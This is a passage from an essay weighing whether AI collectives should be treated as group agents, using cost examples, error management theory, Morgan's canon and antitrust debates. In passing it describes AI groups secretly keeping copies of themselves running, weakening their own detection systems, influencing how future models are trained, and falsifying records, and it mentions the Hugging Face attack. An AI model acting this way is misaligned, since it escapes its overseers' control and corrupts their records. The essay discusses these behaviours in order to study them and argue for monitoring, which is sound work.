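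Jeffrey's advice is still better than announcing a verdict, if researchers also report how the probability changes with their choices. In the rat study, they could have published the number of doubtful growths separately. For an AI collective, they could publish the results at several levels of strictness. This wouldn't entirely answer Douglas, who points out that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them. A hurried reader may remember only the words "group agent", even though the probability was just 8.3%.

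### When a label spreads to other uses

The analysis so far assumes that calling a collective a group agent for monitoring doesn't affect how anyone else treats it. In practice, a phrase from an engineer's report may end up in a newspaper, a court or an advertisement to users. This *spill-over* raises the cost of a mistaken label. In the screening example, following the flags saves 351 compared with monitoring nothing. Suppose that some of the wrong labels reach a court and influence whom it blames, at a cost of 10 for each aggregate. If this happened to all 99 wrongly flagged aggregates, it would cost 990. The labels would therefore do more harm than good once about 35% of the wrong ones influenced a court.

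Denying group agency for one purpose can also affect decisions made for another. If a company's lawyers tell a court that its agents are only separate tools, its engineers may hesitate to record in their logs that the agents are working together. The company might then overlook group agents that it would otherwise have monitored, and each one it overlooks has a cost of 50.

The evidence for spill-over is indirect. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that people's intuitions about which AI systems are persons can lead to political demands for legal rights. Their example is an online community whose members regard AI companions as romantic partners. When a company withdraws a model, some members can feel as if a loved one has died, so they have a reason to campaign for companies to keep old models running. This shows how an attitude formed in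 private life could influence the law, but not that an engineer's label would have the same effect.

There is also evidence that people can use a label for one purpose without extending it to others. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues point out that this practice did not come from a belief that ships are conscious. California's lawyers wrote of "swarms" of coordinated agents without blaming OpenAI any less. However, ships don't talk to people as AI systems do, and a label may be harder for a jury to ignore than for lawyers who have chosen their words carefully.

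One response is to make every label specific to a purpose. Leibo and colleagues recommend dividing personhood into separate rights and responsibilities, so that an AI system might face legal sanctions without having a vote. Fourie would treat any legal agency for AI as a possible addition to the responsibility of developers and owners, not a substitute for it. Reid and colleagues warn that when they write that agents plan or collude, they mean only a pattern of behaviour, not moral agency. Such warnings help careful readers, but somebody who quotes the report can easily leave them out. A narrower phrase, such as "needs joint monitoring", would be harder to mistake for a claim about guilt.

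Other researchers would replace the yes-or-no label with a scale. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals. Regulators could then set different limits for different fields, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. Fourie describes related work by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who profile each system by its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals and its generality. These proposals are mainly about individual systems, but they could be adapted to groups. A profile contains more information than a label, but a regulator who sets a limit still has to choose a threshold, and a newspaper can still call a high-scoring system an "agent". A developer also cannot measure a model once and use the score everywhere. Engin and Hand observe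 in *Toward Adaptive Categories* (2025) that one model may summarise articles in one place and support clinical decisions in another, with very different agency in each.

Operators can plan how to stop AI agents without deciding whether the agents form a group agent. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by who governs the agents. If one organisation governs them all, it can stop them all. If several organisations share a marketplace, they need common rules for stopping one another's agents. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can stop them all. Reid and colleagues also want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, which would help a court assign responsibility however it describes the group.

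The engineers could likewise decide what to monitor by how the agents are connected. Suppose the agents can exchange messages in 200 of the 1,000 collectives, including all 10 group agents. Monitoring all 200 would waste 190 units on aggregates, while following the flags would cost 149 in total. But nobody would have to label any collective a group agent, so this policy would have a lower total cost if more than about 4% of the labels would otherwise have spread to a court. It would miss a group agent that coordinated in a way the engineers had not counted as exchanging messages, such as creating folders in a software store.

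## Arguments that one error is worse in general

If one of the two errors were always worse, people wouldn't need a separate threshold for each purpose. Anyone unsure how much agency a collective has could err on the same side every time. Some arguments favor erring on the side of too much agency, others favor too little, and one favors neither. Most were originally about subjects other than AI, such as snakes, monopolies or chimpanzees.

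### Three things "worse" can mean

Someone who calls one error worse may mean that people make it more often, that a typical case does more harm, or that all the cases together do more harm. The table below shows how an error can be worse in one of these senses but not in another. The numbers of mistakes are made up, and the harm per mistake comes from the screening example. For monitoring, over-attribution does 1 unit of harm and under-attribution does 50. For blame, over-attribution does 10 and under-attribution does 1.

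| Who decides | Over-attributions | Under-attributions | More frequent | Worse per case | Worse in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, monitoring | 90, costing 90 | 2, costing 100 | Over | Under | Under |
| Company B, monitoring | 90, costing 90 | 1, costing 50 | Over | Under | Over |
| Court A, blame | 5, costing 50 | 20, costing 20 | Under | Over | Over |
| Court B, blame | 5, costing 50 | 60, costing 60 | Under | Over | Under |

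The two companies differ by only one overlooked group, but that changes which error does more harm in total. Neither a long list of false alarms nor one terrible miss is therefore enough to show whether over-attribution or under-attribution does more harm.

Even the total cost of each kind of error doesn't show whether people should be more or less suspicious. In the screening example, following the test cost the engineers 99 in false alarms and 50 for the one group agent they missed. An adviser who saw only those two figures might tell them to be less suspicious, but monitoring nothing would have cost 500. The engineers were accepting many small errors to avoid a few large ones.

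### The argument from catastrophe

The main argument that under-attribution is worse has three premises:

1. A group agent that people overlook could do severe and irreversible harm.
2. Checking a group that turns out to be an aggregate costs little.
3. When a miss could be catastrophic and a check is cheap, even a small chance of group agency is a good enough reason to check.

The premise about harm is plausible for some groups. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning, although most of those agents were only looking for clues about a test. A group inside an AI company might do something much harder to undo, such as secretly keeping copies of its members running, weakening the systems meant to detect them, and influencing how the company trains its next models.

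Checks require few resources, as the argument assumes, but over-attribution can also lead people to blame the wrong party, waste weeks looking for a leader, or shut down a hospital's booking agents because they suspect a plot. The argument supports precautions that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, such as watching a group for a few weeks after a repair. It doesn't support treating the group as an agent in every respect, and many of the best precautions, such as system-level tests, don't require that.

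Checks also use up people's attention. Suppose the engineers in the screening example have time to investigate only 30 collectives properly. If they choose 30 at random from the 108 that their test flagged, they will find 2.5 group agents on average, compared with 0.3 if they suspect all 1,000 and choose 30 the same way. Suspecting everything would therefore make them overlook more group agents. They might also become careless, since nearly every investigation would find nothing.

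The hardest objection concerns very small probabilities. If overlooking a group agent could be a million times worse than running a check, the engineers should check any group with more than a one in a million chance of being an agent. It would be hard to show that the thermostats in an office building fall below that threshold. Anyone who imagines a bigger disaster can lower the threshold further, until the answer depends on the size of the imagined disaster and hardly at all on evidence about the group.

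Pascal's wager has the same structure. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because hell would be much worse than an unnecessarily virtuous life. A well-known reply is that some other god might punish people for that choice. Similarly, shutting down a harmless collective that balances a power grid has some tiny chance of causing a disaster of its own, and nobody can say which of the two chances is larger.

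A defender of the argument can avoid this problem by requiring a believable route from the group to the harm. The thermostats can change only the temperature, and they can't exchange plans. A group of coding agents with a shared disk and a company's passwords could do a great deal, in ways engineers can describe. With this restriction, the argument gives a good reason to think under-attribution is worse per case when people are deciding whether to monitor a powerful group. It doesn't show which error is more frequent, and it doesn't apply to a group that only schedules meetings.

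### Snakes and sticks

In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) present error management theory, an account from evolutionary psychology. Its main claim is that when one of two mistakes regularly did our ancestors more harm, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the other. Smoke detectors work on the same principle, because people would rather put up with some false alarms than miss a fire.

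Haselton and Nettle give the example of an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. They suppose that sticks are nine times as common as snakes, that moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, and that ignoring a snake does harm equal to 50 units. The animal then does best to move away even if what it sees is over five times more typical of sticks than of snakes. Since sticks are also much more common, the chance of a snake at that point is only about 2%. This matches the engineers' threshold for monitoring, because there too one error is 50 times as bad as the other.

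Like the engineers who followed their test, the jumpy animal is wrong more often than a calm one, but its mistakes do less harm. Johnson et al. (2013) point out that we sometimes mistake sticks for snakes, which is harmless, but rarely make the opposite mistake.

The theory doesn't favour false alarms in every case. Under Haselton and Nettle's model, a bias against seeing snakes is better if snakes are rare and their bites mild. They also consider a woman judging whether a man would stay and help to raise a child. Suppose 40% of men would desert her, and being deserted would be six times as bad for her as turning away a man who would have stayed. She should then trust only evidence that is about four times as likely to come from a committed man as from a deserter. A court deciding whether to blame an AI collective is in a similar position.

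The snake case also differs from that of an AI collective in two ways. Our ancestors lived among snakes for so long that natural selection fitted their reactions to the real danger. We have no comparable history with AI group agents, so we have no reason to trust our instincts about them. An animal that sees a possible snake also has to react at once, whereas engineers can often switch off one agent and see what the others do.

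McKay and Efferson distinguish acting cautiously from believing something false, since anyone who knows how harmful each error would be can act cautiously while holding accurate beliefs. They argue that error management theory's new claim is that a biased belief can be useful because it produces cautious behaviour. This claim assumes that the creature is limited in how accurate its beliefs can be. Engineers can get round that limit by writing down the probability. They can record an 8.3% chance that a collective is a group agent and monitor it without persuading themselves that it is one. The theory therefore supports acting on weak evidence where a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, but not a habit of concluding that groups are agents.

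### Whether people see agents too readily

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of geometric shapes moving around a box. Nearly everyone described it as a human drama of anger or jealousy. If people see agents this readily, and if people who know they have a bias should correct for it, then we should ask for extra evidence before calling a group of AI systems an agent.

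The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", which makes them infer agents from slight signs, such as a rustle in the leaves. Supporters of this idea explain the bias by error management, because missing a predator is worse than running from the wind. But this explanation weakens the argument that people should lean towards seeing less agency. If people over-detect agents because misses used to be the worse mistake, the bias needs correcting only where that is no longer true.

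The evidence for the device is also poor. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) conclude in *Belief as explanation* that almost 30 years of research has produced no support for it. They point out that Heider and Simmel designed their shapes to move like agents, and that viewers stop seeing agents when experimenters change or remove those movements. The viewers also didn't think that a triangle was really jealous. They were describing the story they thought the experimenters wanted to tell, so the mind they detected was that of the animators. The hundred programs that follow one hidden script are a similar case.

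In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested whether fear makes people see agents that aren't there. In six experiments with 233 people, they used frightening pictures, horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality. Participants then tried to detect a human figure or voice in noise, or judged whether shapes were moving on purpose. The threats didn't increase false detections, and in five of the six experiments people leaned towards answering that nobody was there. Maij and colleagues describe the threats as weak to moderate, so real danger might have more effect. They also cite earlier studies that point the other way, including some in which people saw faces in 30–40% of images of pure noise.

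These experiments all concern individual agents, so they don't test whether people mistake a crowd for a single agent, which is the error that matters for AI collectives.

Willard and Russell-Wilks think that people explain events by appealing to minds when they badly want an explanation and can't find a simpler one, as with droughts or undeserved misfortune. If so, over-attribution should come mostly from people who care what a group of AI systems is doing but can't see how it works. The first reports about Moltbook fit that pattern. People who can see how the group works may be more likely to make the opposite mistake, as OpenAI's responders did when they treated the agents' message board as a security hole. But these are two examples, and nobody has counted how often each error occurs among people who watch AI collectives. It is therefore unproven that over-attribution is more frequent,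 and even if it is, that would not show that it does more harm.

### Morgan's canon

Another reason for caution comes from C. Lloyd Morgan, who helped found the scientific study of animal minds. His dog first lifted the latch of a gate with its head by accident, then learned from its success to open the gate this way. An onlooker might have thought that the dog understood latches. In 1894 Morgan set out the rule now known as Morgan's canon, under which researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Applied to AI collectives, the rule would mean not crediting a group with a goal if its members' separate behaviour could account for what it does.

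Many people defend Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Morgan himself warned that an explanation's simplicity doesn't show it to be true. It's also unclear which explanation of a group is simpler. "The team is trying to keep spending at $1,000" is shorter than separate accounts of what ten purchasing agents do, but it requires an additional agent, the team itself.

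In *How to Study Animal Minds*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues for dropping Morgan's canon. She says that nobody has given a satisfactory account of which faculties are "higher", and that when the evidence doesn't decide between two explanations, researchers should stay undecided instead of accepting the lower one. She also describes Irina Mikhalevich's objection that the canon affects where researchers put their effort. If they spend most of their time improving and testing simple models, those models will end up looking better supported than complex ones that hardly anybody has worked on. The same could happen in research on AI collectives if engineers refine their explanations of single agents for years and never develop a good model of a group.

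In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) think that Morgan had a better argument than his critics allow. He assumed that any creature with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On those assumptions, behaviour that the lower faculty can produce is no evidence that the higher one evolved. This reasoning doesn't apply to software, because a developer can build a group agent deliberately, or produce one by accident when training models to collaborate, whether or not agency gives the group any advantage.

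A narrower version of the canon does apply to groups of AI systems. The encyclopedia suggests using it when researchers already know that a simpler process is present. If a species can learn by association, they should rule that out before crediting it with an understanding of causes. Engineers know that copies of a model often make the same choice without communicating. If a hundred copies all make the same odd request, the engineers should first give one copy the same task alone and see whether it makes the request too. If it does, they don't need a group to explain the request. If it doesn't, the canon gives them no further reason to doubt that the agents are working together. The canon can help engineers decide which explanation to test first, but it doesn't show which error does more harm.

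### Whether events correct the mistake

An error usually does more damage the longer it lasts. Over-attribution might last longer because people can explain away evidence against it. For example, people who believe that the stock market is under attack could change their account of the attacker's goal when the evidence doesn't fit. *Predictive coding in agency detection* argues that most false detections of agents come from strong expectations combined with unreliable evidence, which suggests that believers will keep finding what they expect. By contrast, a group agent that people overlook will keep pursuing its goal and may eventually do something they can't ignore.

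The law professor Frank Easterbrook made a similar argument about competition law. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), he argued that courts should err on the side of excusing business practices they don't understand. He gave three reasons:

1. Most cooperation in business is beneficial, so an unfamiliar practice probably is too.
2. High prices attract competitors, who wear down a monopoly that a court wrongly allows. Nothing similar wears down a precedent that wrongly bans a useful practice.
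3. A useful practice can save money on everything a firm makes, whereas a monopoly does its damage only through the sales that its high prices prevent.

Easterbrook illustrated the first reason with a practice that is harmful in 5% of cases and a legal system that errs 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, the system would condemn 45 harmful ones and 95 beneficial ones. The engineers' test flagged mostly aggregates for the same reason. But Easterbrook supported automatic bans, rather than leniency, for agreements that do nothing except fix prices, because almost all of them are harmful.

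Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, replies that markets often fail to correct themselves. He cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which lasted more than eight years on average. Legal action, not competition, ended 80% of them. Powerful firms can also prevent the correction, as Microsoft did when it shut out rival web browsers. *The Easterbrook Theorem* defends Easterbrook by pointing out that he thought only that the prospect of winning a monopolist's profits limits the damage, not that markets correct themselves perfectly. Thomas Lambert agrees with Easterbrook that the law should minimise the combined cost of errors and of making decisions, but doubts that wrongful convictions are systematically worse than wrongful acquittals.

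The force that corrects mistakes is probably weaker for AI collectives than for markets. A competitor can make money by undercutting a monopoly, but nobody is automatically rewarded for exposing a group of AI agents. People often discover under-attribution only when somebody gets hurt. OpenAI connected its runs to the attack on Hugging Face only after the break-in. A group may also hide the evidence, much as a monopolist shuts out rivals, and some of OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying their records. Correction comes too late if the first unmistakable sign of a group agent is irreversible damage.

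Under-attribution can also become entrenched. Andrews describes how the ecologist Monica Gagliano repeatedly dropped plants of a species that folds its leaves when disturbed. The plants eventually stopped folding their leaves when dropped, but still folded them in response to other disturbances. Gagliano says ten journals rejected her paper because it called this learning. One botanist who heard her present it objected that learning requires a brain. If people likewise decide in advance that only humans can form group agents, nothing an AI collective does will change their minds.

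Over-attribution sometimes ends quickly, as it did with the story of a plot on Moltbook once researchers looked at who was posting. How long either mistake lasts depends on whether somebody tests it. The comparison with competition law shows that a lasting error can do more harm per case than a brief one, but it doesn't show that over-attribution is the lasting error.

### The case for treating the errors alike

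People who study animal minds have argued for decades about a similar pair of errors. Anthropomorphism is wrongly attributing a human trait to an animal, and *anthropectomy* is wrongly denying that it has one. Many researchers worry more about anthropomorphism. In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (2014), Andrews and her fellow philosopher Brian Huss argue that the usual statistical methods don't justify this.

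Researchers usually begin with a null hypothesis, an assumption they keep unless the evidence goes against it. In research on animal minds, the null hypothesis is nearly always that the animal lacks the trait being studied. Psychology students learn that rejecting a true null hypothesis (a false positive) is worse than failing to reject a false one (a false negative). It seems to follow that anthropomorphism, which is the false positive here, is worse than anthropectomy, the false negative.

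Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, reply that this depends on what a false negative is. It could mean failing to reject the assumption that chimpanzees lack some trait when they have it. A researcher who does this has only left the matter open, without making a false claim, so the mistake may well be less serious than a false positive. But anthropectomy is the claim that the trait is absent, which goes further than leaving the matter open. There is also no good reason to start by assuming the trait is absent. Textbooks advise choosing the dull result as the null hypothesis, but people disagree about which result is dull. Some would be amazed if chimpanzees could read minds as we do, and others if our closest relatives had none of our psychological traits.

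Alternatively, a false negative could mean accepting that chimpanzees lack the trait when they have it. That is anthropectomy, but like a false positive, it's also a false claim about chimpanzees. Andrews and Huss conclude, "It's a wash." They add that sceptics can't defend themselves by saying they only withhold judgment, because many flatly state that animals lack these abilities. *Not null enough* (Bausman and Halina 2018) reaches the related conclusion that researchers have no right to label the simpler hypothesis a "null" and accept it until somebody refutes it.

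The difference between withholding a claim and denying it matters for AI collectives too. If a test finds no collective goal, engineers can report that they found none, but not yet that the group is an aggregate. They should also report how often the test misses a real group agent.

Other parts of the debate apply less well to AI collectives. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that when humans and other apes behave alike, we should expect similar minds, because we share an ancestor. AI collectives and human organisations share no ancestor, so his argument gives no reason to expect group agency in an AI collective that behaves like an organisation. How its members communicate and what their developers trained them to do are better guides to whether it has group agency.

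Withholding judgment also has different consequences outside science. A researcher can leave a question about chimpanzees open for ten years without making a false claim. Engineers who leave open whether a group of AI systems is an agent still have to decide whether to monitor it tonight. If they don't monitor it, they run the same risk as if they were sure it was an aggregate.

Andrews and Huss compare the errors as mistakes of fact, and in that respect neither is worse. That removes one reason to assume that a collective is an aggregate until somebody proves otherwise. It doesn't settle which mistake does more harm, because two equally false beliefs about a group can lead people to act very differently.
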